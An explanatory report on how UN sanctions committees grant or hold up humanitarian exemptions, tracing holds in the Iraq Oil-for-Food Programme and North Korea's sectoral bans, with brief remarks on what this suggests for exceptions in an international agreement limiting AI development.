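# Humanitarian exemptions from UN sanctions: committee holds, Resolution 2664, and what they suggest for exceptions in an AI agreement

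## What a sanctions committee is, and how one member can hold up aid

United Nations sanctions are restrictions that the Security Council imposes on a country, an armed group or named individuals, and that all UN member states must enforce. Some are narrow, such as a travel ban on one general, while others stop trade in whole classes of goods. Sanctions seldom target relief supplies, but they still restrict them, because a ban on importing vehicles, for example, also covers trucks that carry vaccines. The Council has therefore provided for humanitarian exemptions, and in many cases an aid organisation must ask a sanctions committee for one.

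### Who sits on a committee

A sanctions committee administers one set of UN sanctions. It has the same fifteen members as the Security Council: the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten states that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. The committee usually meets in private, with more junior diplomats than those who attend the Council.

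The committee for North Korea is known as the 1718 Committee, after the resolution that created it in October 2006 in response to the country's first nuclear test. According to the UN Security Council's own description of its mandate, the committee decides on requests for exemptions, adds people and entities to the sanctions list, takes up alleged violations and reports to the Council every 90 days. A chair from one of the member states runs its business. Even that post depends on agreement among the members. Greece took the chair for 2025 only after the Council had settled its appointments in May of that year, and Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) recorded that the 2026 chair was still vacant because members could not agree on who should lead which committee. (Security Council Report is an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work.)

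### Why consensus gives every member a veto

In the Council, a resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes and fails if a permanent member votes against it. The vote is public, and a state that casts a veto generally has to explain itself on camera. Sanctions committees instead decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of the fifteen members opposes it.

The UN Charter doesn't require committees to decide by consensus; that rule comes from the guidelines that committees adopt for their own work. The same fifteen states sit on the Council and on each committee, so if a committee decided by majority, its members could approve something that a permanent member would have vetoed in the Council. Consensus prevents this, but it gives every member a veto. Denmark, an elected member in 2026, cannot block a Council resolution alone, but it can block any decision in a sanctions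 committee.

Elected members may be less able to use this power than the permanent five. Kapoor (2024), in a primer on the Council written at Harvard Law School, writes that the permanent members have decades of continuous experience and large teams of lawyers and policy staff in New York and at home, which states elected for two years often lack. A small mission may struggle to examine a technical request closely enough to object to it, or to argue with a larger mission that has done so.

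Secrecy makes it easier for any member to block a proposal. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), which govern the committee for Haiti, keep meetings closed unless the committee decides otherwise. A member that blocks a proposal there does not have to defend its position in public, and outsiders tend to learn which member it was only when diplomats tell them.

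### One request, step by step

Committees handle most routine business in writing, without meeting. They use what UN documents call a no-objection procedure, in which silence counts as consent.

As a UN agency, the World Health Organization (WHO) can write directly to the committee's secretary to request, for example, permission to bring tents into North Korea for use in floods and other emergencies. A charity would normally apply through a government, or through the senior UN official for the country if no government will submit the request. The UN Security Council's *Humanitarian Exemption Requests*, a page of instructions for applicants, calls for details of the goods and their quantities, the make and model where possible, the North Korean recipients, the shipping route, every party involved and the payments between them. The applicant must also describe how it will prevent diversion,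 meaning the use of exempted goods for a prohibited purpose or by a prohibited person.

The proposed decision then goes to all fifteen members with a deadline. Under the North Korea sanctions committee's guidelines, members have five working days to respond. The deadline can be shorter in urgent cases, but is usually at least two working days (Security Council Report, *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee*, 2018).

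If nobody responds, the proposal passes. The committee sends the applicant a letter with an annex that lists the approved goods, and the applicant can show both to suppliers, banks and customs officers. The approval normally lasts nine months, as it did for WHO's tents, which were approved from 20 July 2023 to 20 April 2024.

Any member can object to the request, and the proposal then fails because the committee decides by consensus. The Haiti guidelines set out a very similar procedure in more detail. They allow the chair to try to broker an agreement and, if that fails, to refer the matter to the full Council. There, the other states can outvote an elected member, but a permanent member can veto the proposal.

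The other way to stop a request is a hold. Formally, a member that places a hold is only asking for more time, but the proposal cannot pass while the hold lasts. Under the Haiti guidelines, once one member has placed a hold, the matter becomes "pending" and any other member may add its own. Every hold must be lifted before the proposal can go through, so a government that has satisfied the first member may still have to satisfy others. A member with a hold in place may ask the committee to seek more information, but the decision-making rules do not require it to have a question or give a reason.

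A hold in the 1718 Committee is normally limited to six months, but a member can ask for up to three more in "extraordinary circumstances". Security Council Report's *Chronology of Events* dates the nine-month ceiling to guidelines that the committee published in December 2014. Nine months is a very long time for an aid organisation. A hold of that length lasts as long as an exemption normally does, and seed that arrives six months after the planting season is of little use.

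The end of the period does not guarantee approval either. Under the Haiti guidelines, a pending proposal passes automatically after six months unless the committee has granted an extension or a member with a hold has turned it into an objection. The limit forces that member to decide, but it can still object on the last day. The same guidelines cancel a member's hold when that member leaves the Council, but this affects only elected members because the five permanent members never leave.

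### A hold on seven ships

Members can also place holds on matters other than aid, such as proposals to sanction ships. In November 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington wanted UN sanctions on seven vessels for carrying North Korean coal and iron ore to China. The official said such exports traditionally earn North Korea between $200 million and $400 million a year (Cyprus Mail, *US wants UN sanctions on seven vessels over North Korea exports*, 2025). The sanctions could take effect five days after circulation unless a member state rejected them (The Washington Times, 2025).

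The United States submitted its proposal on 5 December. China and Russia then appear to have placed a hold on it until mid-June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). That date fits the guidelines, since five working days from 5 December end on 12 December, and the ordinary six-month limit on a hold would then run out on 12 June.

The hold kept the ships off the UN list, but it did not suspend the rest of the sanctions. States must seize a vessel in their ports if they have reasonable grounds to believe it carried banned cargo, whether or not the committee has listed it. South Korea seized one suspected ship in July 2026, as The Korea Times' *S. Korea seizes cargo vessel suspected of violating UN sanctions* (2026) reported. Other committees still list vessels when no member objects. The committee for Libya added one on 24 November 2026, according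 to a UN notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council Committee concerning Libya Adds Vessel to Its Sanctions List* (2026).

A hold leaves things as they are, so it keeps an unlisted ship off the blacklist but also keeps a banned aid shipment banned. One can defend the consensus rule for blacklists on the ground that nobody should be listed unless all fifteen members agree. That defence does not apply to requests for permission, because the applicant starts from a prohibition and one government can keep it in place with a hold or an objection, as aid organisations working in North Korea found in 2025.

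### Permission in advance, or a standing exception

Sanctions regimes can let aid through in two basic ways. One is a case-by-case exemption, the procedure WHO followed for its tents, in which the committee gives permission in advance for one named project or shipment. The other is a standing carve-out, or standing exception, a rule that places a whole class of activity outside the prohibition so that nobody has to ask permission.

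UN texts use "exemption" and "exception" loosely, and often put arrangements that need a committee's approval under the same heading as those that don't. Under the North Korea sanctions, for example, fuel for essential humanitarian needs requires the committee's approval in advance, but an airline may refuel a civilian passenger plane abroad for a flight to North Korea and back without asking anyone. Security Council Report lists both as "exemptions", although a committee member can place a hold only on the first.

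Some rules fall in between. Since 2016 states have had to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people who represent North Korea or are officially sponsored by it. Medical exchanges are exempt. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, the committee must approve each case. In every other field, the state concerned decides for itself and notifies the committee beforehand. The drafters thus combined a standing exception, a permission requirement and a duty to notify in one paragraph, according to how dangerous they thought each subject was.

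Under case-by-case exemptions, any committee member can stop an activity just by placing a hold on it. Once the Council has adopted a standing carve-out, the activity goes ahead by default, and a government that wants to end it has to win a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. If the carve-out has an expiry date, though, its supporters need the votes to renew it. Under a carve-out, the committee also no longer sees each shipment before it leaves, so it has to rely on aid organisations, banks and national authorities, which may notice diversion only after it has happened.

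### Freezing assets and banning goods

It also matters which prohibition the exception applies to. An asset freeze prohibits making funds, economic resources or other assets available to listed people and entities. "Economic resources" covers almost any property that someone could use to obtain money, goods or services, including ships. So an aid organisation can breach an asset freeze by paying a fee to a ministry that a listed person controls, or by handing equipment to a listed company.

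Sectoral measures ban whole categories of trade, whoever the recipient is. The UN Security Council's table of measures against North Korea includes a ban on supplying the country with any industrial machinery, transport vehicles, iron, steel or other metals, and an annual cap of 500,000 barrels on refined petroleum. In 2019 WHO, which was not under sanctions itself, needed the committee's approval to import three vehicles for the exclusive use of its office in Pyongyang, because the ban covered vehicles.

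One delivery can fall under both an asset freeze and a sectoral ban. If a charity ships a steel water tank and pays a listed firm to unload it, the payment falls under the asset freeze and the tank under the ban on metals. Resolution 2664 of December 2022 created a standing exception to UN asset freezes but left sectoral measures as they were, so it doesn't exempt the tank.

An international agreement to limit AI development would face a similar problem, because the chips and large training runs it restricted could also be used for medicine, weather forecasting or AI safety research. Its drafters would have to choose between two ways of allowing these uses. A body could approve them one at a time, but a single government might be able to hold up approval. A standing exception would remove that risk, but someone might abuse it.

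## Iraq, 1990 to 2003: contracts on hold and the move to a list of controlled goods

In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 661, which banned almost all trade with Iraq and created a sanctions committee, the 661 Committee, to oversee the ban. For nearly twelve years, the committee had to approve most civilian imports case by case. In 2002 the Council reversed the rule, so that civilian goods could go ahead unless they appeared on a list of items with possible military uses.

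### Every contract before the committee

The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) describes the 661 Committee's work in detail. Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up the inquiry, led by the former US central banker Paul Volcker, to investigate corruption in the UN's Iraq programme. The 661 Committee adopted its consensus rule at its second meeting, but the investigators could not tell from the minutes why. It went on to hold 247 formal meetings, all closed to the public.

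At first the committee had a modest workload. Donors had to notify it before sending food and get its approval before sending other essential civilian goods. Iraq itself could buy little because it could not legally export most of its oil.

That changed with the Oil-for-Food Programme, which the Council created through Resolution 986 in April 1995 and Iraq accepted in May 1996. Iraq could sell oil again, but buyers paid into a UN-controlled escrow account, and the money for Iraq's own purchases could be spent only on food, medicine and other essential civilian needs. The first goods arrived in March 1997. The Council initially let Iraq sell $2 billion of oil every 180 days, raised the limit to $5.256 billion in February 1998 and abolished it in December 1999. Meanwhile the programme expanded from food and medicine into electricity, water, schools, housing and telephones. By 30 November 2000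 the UN had received 13,038 applications worth $20.95 billion for central and southern Iraq alone, according to a briefing to the Council by the programme's director, Benon Sevan (*Introductory statement*, 2000).

The Iraqi government signed each contract with a foreign supplier, whose own government forwarded it to the UN Secretariat. Officials there examined the price and checked that the goods were on the approved list of humanitarian supplies and that the escrow account had enough money. They then circulated the contract under the no-objection procedure to committee members, who originally had two days to respond if it was for food or medicine and seven days for anything else.

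Most committee members did little checking of their own, and Norway, Syria and the Netherlands told the Volcker inquiry that they had never placed a hold. The United States, however, sent every application to Washington, where the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies examined it. Britain used its customs service, export-control officials and defence ministry to check applications. Germany and Japan also read the contracts closely when they sat on the committee.

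American and British officials estimated for the inquiry that the United States had placed about 90 per cent of the holds and Britain about 10 per cent. Joy Gordon, a sanctions scholar at Loyola University Chicago, puts the US share at 90 to 95 per cent in MERIP's *The Enduring Lessons of the Iraq Sanctions* (2020). The British government gave similar figures. Hain (2000), then a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that about $2.2 billion of contracts were on hold in early November, $0.3 billion (14 per cent) of them at Britain's request.

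### How much was on hold

The value of contracts on hold more than tripled between mid-2000 and mid-2002. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, read out a total for March 2000, taken from Secretariat data, at the UN Security Council's *4120th Meeting* (2000). UN News' *Iraq* and the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, a British group, relayed totals from Sevan's office in 2001. The group also circulated a report that Sevan had written to the committee's chairman around the end of that year to express "grave concern" at the surge. The last total comes from the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002).

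| Date | Value on hold | Contracts covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2000 | $1.75 billion | Humanitarian goods | UN Security Council |
| Mid-June 2000 | Under $1.34 billion | Humanitarian goods, central and southern Iraq | Sevan |
| 30 November 2000 | $2.52 billion (1,374 applications) | Humanitarian goods, central and southern Iraq | Sevan |
| Early February 2001 | $3.18 billion | Humanitarian goods and oil equipment | Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq |
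| 11 May 2001 | $3.7 billion | All contracts | UN News |
| Around the end of 2001 | Nearly $5 billion | All contracts | Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq |
| Late June 2002 | Over $5.4 billion (2,202 applications) | All contracts | United Nations |

The fall in spring 2000 followed a campaign by Sevan's office, which got members to release $608 million of contracts in two months. Part of the later rise reflected higher oil income, which paid for more contracts. But between mid-June and the end of November 2000, the proportion on hold also grew, from 11.4 to 15 per cent of the value circulated to the committee. The proportion was highest for infrastructure. By the end of November, members had placed holds on 45 per cent of telecommunications goods by value, 34 per cent of electrical goods and 20 per cent of goods for water and sanitation.

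### Dual use, and a harbour dredger

The main reason the United States and Britain gave for their holds was "dual use", meaning that a civilian product might also have a military purpose. A corrosion-resistant pump, for example, can move chemicals in a water-treatment plant or in a weapons factory. One US official acknowledged to the Independent Inquiry Committee that the United States defined dual use more broadly than other members did. The United States also placed holds when it suspected that a supplier was an Iraqi front company, or when it needed more time to read long documents. British officials said they weighed the weapons risk against the humanitarian effect of each hold.

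A hold on a single harbour dredger could delay many other goods. Ships brought bulk food to the southern Iraqi port of Umm Qasr, where silt routinely kept larger vessels from reaching the berths. Crews often had to unload in deeper water and ferry the cargo in on smaller boats. Iraq had signed a contract for a dredger under the phase of the programme that ran from May to December 1999. Annan reported in the United Nations' *Iraq* (2000) that the contract was still on hold in March 2000 because of possible dual use, with a request for technical specifications outstanding. He also faulted Iraq for failing, in some phases, to submit contracts for port equipment that it had included in its own plans.

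Holds on oil equipment had a wider effect, because oil sales paid for everything else. At the end of January 2000, $291 million of spare parts and equipment for the oil industry was on hold, more than the roughly $250 million that had arrived. Some suppliers refused to deliver at the agreed price after a long hold, so Iraq had to renegotiate or find another seller. Oil production had recently fallen by 300,000 barrels a day, or 10 per cent, which UN oil experts blamed on a shortage of parts. In June 2000 Annan told the Council that holds had also delayed urgent repairs to water and sanitation systems and that health care had suffered as a result (United Nations, 2000).

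### Collective punishment or arms control

Critics said the holds punished all Iraqis for the conduct of a dictator they could not remove. Gordon's 2002 essay *Cool War* accused the United States of using sanctions as a deadly weapon and of citing security concerns that UN weapons inspectors had not corroborated. According to the publisher's summary of Gordon's *Invisible War*, the United States defined dual use so broadly that it could include water pipes, laundry detergent and child vaccines.

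Lavrov, the Russian ambassador, complained to the Council in March 2000 that the holds were arbitrary. He said members blocked goods from some countries but approved similar goods from others without difficulty. Diplomats who spoke to the Volcker inquiry disagreed about the motive for the holds. A Dutch official suggested that the United States was using them to pursue regime change. A Portuguese official considered the American and British holds restrictive but not malicious, and said that only those two countries had the resources to screen the contracts.

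At the same Council meeting, James Cunningham replied for the United States that Iraq had not accounted for its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and that sanctions were the only leverage to make it do so. He blamed civilian hardship on the Iraqi government, which he said under-ordered food and medicine, left supplies in warehouses and took kickbacks from suppliers. Hain said that most British holds were temporary and that Iraqi bureaucracy was delaying $1.1 billion of goods that the committee had already approved.

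Cunningham also cited a study by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which found child mortality below pre-war levels in the Kurdish north, where UN agencies ran the programme, but above them in the rest of Iraq. Both areas were under the same sanctions, but far fewer applications for the north were on hold. According to Sevan's figures for November 2000, members had holds on 7 of the 3,181 applications that UN agencies had made for the north, against 1,374 of the 13,038 for the rest of the country. This fits the American position that the danger lay in who received the goods, but it also means that the north had escaped most of the delays that critics were complaining about.

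The evidence on harm is mixed. Acute malnutrition among children under five in central and southern Iraq fell from 11 per cent in 1996 to 5.4 per cent in 2002, even as the holds mounted, according to preliminary findings that Annan gave the Council. The case against the holds is stronger for infrastructure and medicine. In late 2002 Iraq was short of pre-anaesthetics and laboratory reagents because of members' dual-use concerns. Omar Dewachi's chapter in *Humanitarian Consequences* (ed. Gordon, 2025) traces lasting damage to Iraqi health care partly to holds on medical goods.

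The holds' effect on arms control is also hard to judge. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. But the arms embargo, years of inspections and the limits on how Iraq could spend its legal oil income may explain much of this.

The holds did not stop financial abuse. Iraq demanded kickbacks, often of about 10 per cent, from companies that sold it humanitarian goods, and suppliers could recover the money by inflating their prices. UN staff told the sanctions committee about a number of contracts with suspiciously high prices. The Independent Inquiry Committee found apparently only one case in which a member placed a hold on one of these contracts because of its price. Reviewing every contract in advance did not prevent a large diversion of money, at least while the reviewers were mainly looking for weapons components.

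### Resolution 1284: a list of approved goods

The Council's first remedy was Resolution 1284 of December 1999, which provided for lists of goods that would no longer need the committee's approval. Officials called this the "green list". The UN's Iraq office drew up the lists with UN agencies and the Iraqi government, and technical experts checked them for items already subject to weapons monitoring (United Nations). Once the 661 Committee had approved a list, the office could clear any contract that contained only listed goods and had only to notify the committee.

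The lists eventually covered food, health, education, agriculture, and water and sanitation. A group of experts could approve oil equipment under a similar procedure. By the end of November 2000, UN officials had used these procedures to clear 1,344 applications worth $2.89 billion without circulating them to the committee.

Yet the value on hold nearly doubled in the second half of that year. The green list covered only the goods that members had least reason to fear, such as food and standard medicines, and everything else still needed consent. Members could also delay the lists themselves. Sevan's office submitted a list of oil equipment on 8 August 2000, but the committee did not approve it until 1 December, four days before the end of the six-month phase it was meant for.

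### Resolution 1409: a list of controlled goods

In November 2001 the Council provisionally approved a different kind of list, the Goods Review List, to take effect the following May (United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme for Six Months*, 2001). It named the items that might have a military use, and civilian goods not on it could go ahead without the committee's approval. The list was 300 pages long, according to an American government summary, *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*. The Council adopted the final version unanimously in Resolution 1409 on 14 May 2002.

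The full procedure, which the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) reproduces, worked as follows:

1. The supplier's government, or a UN agency, sent the contract and its technical specifications to the UN's Iraq office, which had ten working days to register it.
2. Experts from the UN weapons inspectorate, UNMOVIC, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had ten working days to look for listed items. If they did not act in time, the contract counted as approved.
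3. If the experts found nothing on the list, the sale could go ahead. If they found a listed item, they explained why in writing, and the supplier's government could ask them to reconsider. The other goods in the contract could proceed separately.
4. The 661 Committee had ten working days to approve a listed item, approve it with conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. Silence again meant approval. If a member asked for information, the committee had 20 working days to act after receiving it.

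A member could no longer place a hold on a contract just to get more time to study it. Experts from two international bodies first had to find that the contract included an item on a list the Council had published in advance. Members could still ask for copies of contracts the experts had cleared, but only for information.

The committee kept its consensus rule for listed items, so one member could still block them. The resolution left changes to the list to the Council, where an elected member has no veto. In December 2002 the Council adjusted the entries for biological, chemical and missile-related goods. Thirteen members voted in favour, while Russia and Syria abstained (United Nations, 2002). *Resolution 1454 (2002)* (UN Security Council, 2002) also ordered regular reviews of the list, with the committee recommending additions and deletions.

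If the drafters of a green list forget a harmless product, it stays banned until someone approves it, whereas a dangerous product left off a review list is allowed. The same trade-off would arise with lists of permitted AI activity. The Goods Review List could be permissive partly because military goods remained illegal even if they weren't on it.

### What became of the backlog

Resolution 1409 also dealt with the 2,202 contract applications already on hold. The UN's Iraq office returned those containing items on an older UN list of monitored dual-use goods, and suppliers could resubmit them under the new rules. It sent the rest to UNMOVIC and the IAEA for a fresh review.

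By 31 October 2002 the experts had reassessed 1,847 applications worth $4.69 billion. They found no listed items in 760, worth just over $1 billion, which the UN's Iraq office then approved. The approved goods included medicines, water-treatment equipment, generators and pumps. The experts found listed items in 83 of the old contracts and asked for more information on 1,006, worth over $3.33 billion.

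Nine in ten of the contracts on which the experts had reached a conclusion contained nothing on the list. This supports the critics' view that the holds had covered many harmless goods, although the office had already removed the more suspect contracts and the experts had yet to decide on the largest ones. New contracts seldom caused difficulty, and 3.3 per cent of all the applications the experts had reviewed by then, old and new, contained a listed item. In October the committee agreed to a "blue list" of 5,888 products that the UN's Iraq office could approve without consulting the experts.

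Applications for goods that Iraq bought outside the Oil-for-Food Programme still went directly to the committee, without expert review. Annan's November 2002 report found that this appeared to have caused many unnecessary holds and refusals, which members rarely lifted. It suggested extending expert review to these goods.

Even after approvals sped up, a lack of funds could delay deliveries. Iraq's oil exports had dropped from more than 2 million barrels a day in 2000 to under 1 million, partly because Iraq had suspended sales and partly because of a dispute with the committee over prices. As a result, 1,552 approved contracts worth $2.98 billion had no funding at the end of October 2002.

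The new system had been running for less than a year when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Council lifted the economic sanctions that May and ordered the programme to close by November. According to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme (2003), some 5,000 contracts worth about $10 billion had by then been approved and funded but still awaited delivery, and officials had to decide which of them Iraq still needed.

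## North Korea, 2006 to mid-2018: why aid came to need the committee's permission

After Iraq, the Security Council moved away from banning a country's entire trade. Do (2018) writes in *Sanctions Against North Korea and Humanitarian Exemptions* that every set of sanctions the Council has adopted since 1994 has been "targeted", meaning aimed at particular people, goods or sectors. Do also warns that bans on key sectors can do nearly as much damage as a full embargo. The sanctions on North Korea started narrow and at first barely affected aid. By the end of 2017, they covered so many goods that a charity needed the 1718 Committee's permission to send shovels.

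### From weapons to whole industries

Resolution 1718 of October 2006 banned supplies for North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, along with major weapons and luxury goods. The luxury goods ban was aimed at the country's elite. The resolution also imposed an asset freeze and a travel ban on people the committee listed. After nuclear tests in 2009 and 2013, the Council tightened restrictions on banking and cash shipments and added more names to the list.

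These measures had little visible effect on the wider economy. North Korea's trade with China grew from $1.7 billion in 2006 to $6.54 billion in 2013 (Féron, Eriksson Fortier et al., 2019, *The Human Costs and Gendered Impact of Sanctions on North Korea*). Coal and clothing, two of the main exports, were still legal, and China enforced the sanctions loosely. North Korea also continued its weapons programme, carrying out two more nuclear tests in 2016.

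The Council then began to cut off the country's income, and later its imports of industrial goods.

| Date | Resolution | Main new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 2270 | Exports of coal, iron ore and other minerals, with an exemption for trade that supported people's livelihoods |
| November 2016 | 2321 | Exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc; a cap on coal exports |
| August 2017 | 2371 | All exports of coal, iron, lead ore and seafood; new joint ventures |
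| September 2017 | 2375 | Textile exports; existing joint ventures; caps on oil imports |
| December 2017 | 2397 | Exports of farm produce, machinery and electrical equipment; imports of machinery, vehicles and metals; a tighter cap on refined petroleum |

Féron and colleagues object that the Council sanctioned entire industries whether or not anyone had shown a link to the nuclear programme. In the Council's defence, it had tried narrower sanctions for ten years, during which North Korea increased its earnings abroad and kept testing weapons.

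The new bans did cut trade. North Korean exports to China fell by 88.2 per cent in 2018 and imports from China by 29.9 per cent, according to a chapter by Suzy Kim and Kevin Gray in the volume edited by Gordon. But the nuclear and missile programmes were still intact in early 2019, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019). (The panel was a group of up to eight specialists who monitored the sanctions for the committee.)

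### A ban written in customs codes

The ban on machinery, vehicles and metals in paragraph 7 of Resolution 2397 was the main reason aid came before the committee. The Council defined these goods by their chapters in the Harmonized System, which customs officers worldwide use to classify goods. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018) lists chapters 72 to 83 for metals, 84 and 85 for machinery and electrical equipment, and 86 to 89 for vehicles.

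Customs codes classify a product by its material or function, regardless of who will use it. Chapter 84 therefore includes both pumps for village wells and machine tools for arms factories. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) drew up a list, with help from aid organisations, of humanitarian goods that the ban covered. It included hand tools, irrigation equipment, tractors, metal pipes and water tanks, water filters, generators, vaccine refrigerators, ambulances and wheelchairs. It also included screws and nails, which are parts of many other products or their packaging.

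Even the most detailed codes often cover both aid supplies and heavy industrial equipment. Well-drilling equipment, for instance, has the same code as all other "boring and sinking machinery". Customs officers in a transit country seized an American charity's hygiene kits because they contained nail clippers, and released them only after six weeks.

It was less clear whether medical devices were banned. Syringes, X-ray machines and microscopes belong to chapter 90, which paragraph 7 does not mention, but many of them contain metal or electronic parts. The panel treated them as banned, arguing that the committee's decision to grant UNICEF an exemption for X-ray machines in October 2018 implied that the machines needed one. *Making Use of Humanitarian Exemptions to Sanctions against North Korea* (Cho, 2022) reports that UNICEF's request covered 35 items, including refrigerated trucks. The trucks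 plainly did need permission, so the exemption is weak evidence that the X-ray machines did too. An aid organisation still had good reason to ask first, since it could not know how a customs officer would read the rule.

Food and medicines did not need an exemption. But most organisations asked for permission to send everything, to avoid an accidental breach, according to C. Yoonhee Ryder, Edward Ham and Kee Park in another chapter of Gordon's volume. The panel also noticed that some requests included goods that were not banned. UN agencies were also unsure of the rules. Several wrote to the committee in 2018 to ask whether their work in North Korea was allowed, and the committee answered only some of them.

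While Iraq's Goods Review List restricted only the civilian goods it named, paragraph 7 of Resolution 2397 banned whole chapters of the customs code, and anyone with a harmless product had to request an exemption. In 2017 the Council wanted to put pressure on North Korea's economy as well as keep out weapons parts, so a list of dangerous items would not have served its purpose. This broader aim made it much harder to separate aid from the goods the Council meant to stop.

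### Paragraph 25

The Council had foreseen that its bans might affect aid. In paragraph 25 of Resolution 2397, it declared that the sanctions were not intended to harm civilians or restrict humanitarian assistance. It also let the committee exempt any activity, case by case, if the committee decided that the exemption was necessary for the work of international and non-governmental organisations helping North Korean civilians, or for "any other purpose consistent with the objectives of these resolutions". The Council took most of this wording from paragraph 46 of Resolution 2321, which it had adopted a year earlier, before it banned machinery and metals.

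This power is broad enough to cover a truck, a water pipe or a bank transfer, but paragraph 25 leaves the decision entirely to the committee. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not define which goods count as humanitarian, so each of the fifteen members can apply its own test of what is necessary before consenting.

North Korea's own institutions cannot apply for exemptions. Féron and colleagues give the example of a cooperative farm that wants to import water equipment from China. Chinese customs would stop the goods because the farm could not get the right papers. North Korea's health ministry has the same problem if it needs a new motherboard for an X-ray machine. Ryder, Ham and Park write that the government sometimes buys medical supplies by illicit means. They also stress that the government has the primary responsibility for its people's needs.

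The Council may have had good reason to exclude a government that was evading sanctions on a large scale. But the restriction means exemptions can protect only aid from abroad, and most North Koreans get their food and health care mainly from domestic farms and state clinics.

### Months of waiting in 2018

Between January 2018 and January 2019, the committee received 25 requests for humanitarian exemptions. When the UN Panel of Experts counted them, the committee had approved 16, applicants had withdrawn 2, and 7 were still pending. Ryder, Ham and Park put the average approval time in 2018 at 99 days. The slowest approval, for the Irish charity Concern Worldwide, took 165 days.

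The Eugene Bell Foundation, which treats tuberculosis patients in North Korea, applied in February 2018 to build a prefabricated hospital ward. According to Cho, the committee approved the request nine months later, at the end of November. Nine months is also the maximum length of a hold, but Cho does not report whether any member placed one.

Other cases come from a letter that the UN's staff in North Korea sent to the panel in December 2018 and updated at the end of January. Many of the applicants were charities applying through a government, and their requests often spent longer with the government than with the committee. One charity wanted to send a pasteuriser and other equipment for processing milk for children. It applied to a member state on 20 April 2018, and the request reached the committee 53 days later, on 12 June. The committee approved it 42 days after that, on 24 July. The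 equipment arrived at the end of November, so the charity had to put off production until 2019.

In May 2018 a government received requests for greenhouses and a diesel generator, for six biogas digesters, and for iron bars and wire to protect farmland from floods. All were still pending at the end of January 2019, more than eight months later, and the letter does not record any of them reaching the committee. Some requests that charities made in the autumn were also delayed at the government stage. One, for wheelchairs, crutches and hearing aids, reached a government on 12 October and the committee on 3 January 2019, and the committee approved it 27 days later.

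It is therefore hard to know how much of the delay came from holds. The letter's entries on agriculture, nutrition and disaster projects don't identify the governments that kept requests waiting or any committee member that placed a hold, and they don't include reasons. A member may have suspected diversion or wanted more information, or an official in a national capital may not have forwarded the file. The entries support the complaint that applicants faced long waits, but they don't show that any particular member was blocking aid in early 2018.

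The letter's account of the harm comes from the agencies that were waiting, which wanted a faster procedure but were also best placed to know what harm a delay would do. A greenhouse that arrives after the winter, for example, cannot produce seedlings for spring planting. The United States proposed clearer instructions for applicants in July 2018, according to Arab News' *UN moves to unblock humanitarian aid to North Korea*, and the committee adopted its guidance on 6 August.

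Exemptions were only one of six problems that aid agencies described to the panel. The others involved banks, customs clearance, reluctant suppliers, rising costs and falling donations. The South Korean charity Medical Aid for Children needed three months to ship fever medicine and antibiotics, though neither was banned. It first had to check its goods against UN, US and South Korean sanctions, and shipping companies feared American penalties.

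UN approval did not guarantee that a bank would cooperate, either. In August 2016 Russia's Sputnik Bank received a UN exemption to handle humanitarian payments. UN agencies then sent money through Germany's Commerzbank to Sputnik and on to North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. Commerzbank pulled out in September 2017 because it feared accidentally breaching sanctions, and no other bank took its place. Some aid workers began carrying cash into the country.

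### An estimate of 3,968 deaths

In August 2019, Kee Park, a physician and lecturer at Harvard Medical School, published an estimate of the resulting deaths with Miles Kim and Jessup Jong on 38 North, a website that analyzes North Korea. *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls for Humanitarian Aid* concluded that sanctions delays and a lack of funding together might have caused about 4,000 preventable deaths in 2018. In October 2019, Féron and colleagues gave the exact figure as 3,968.

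The October report does not confirm the estimate independently, because it relies on the August calculation and Park was one of its seven authors. Park also co-wrote the chapter with the 99-day average. Korea Peace Now's *First Comprehensive Assessment of the Impact of Sanctions Against North Korea* states that the October report's sponsor was a campaign for a peace agreement in Korea. None of this is a reason to dismiss the figures, but they all come from a small circle of researchers.

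The calculation covers four UN programmes. For each one, Park, Kim and Jong took the number of people the UN had planned to help in 2018 and subtracted the number it reached. They then used published research to estimate how many of the people it missed would have survived with the programme's help.

| Programme | People targeted | Not reached | Estimated deaths | Part assigned to exemption delays |
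|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of severe acute malnutrition | 60,000 | 5,000 | 1,650 | 223 |
| Vitamin A for young children | 1,600,000 | 83,565 | 343 | 46 |
| Water, sanitation and hygiene | 356,891 | 91,891 | 703 | 95 |
| Emergency reproductive health kits | 341,500 | 337,750 | 1,272 | 172 |
| Total | 2,358,391 | 518,206 | 3,968 | 535 |

(The last column adds up to 536 because of rounding.)

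The health kits contain supplies for treating severe bleeding and other complications of childbirth. Park, Kim and Jong assumed, from an analysis of earlier studies, that a kit reduces deaths by 32.2 per cent among mothers and 35.5 per cent among newborns. This led to their estimates of 72 deaths among women and 1,200 among infants. The figure for women implies a death rate of about 66 per 100,000 births without the kits, but Ryder, Ham and Park cite a rate of 106 for 2019, which would raise the 72 deaths to about 115. The malnutrition figure is even more sensitive to its assumptions, since it implies that treatment would have saved 33 of every 100 children who missed it.

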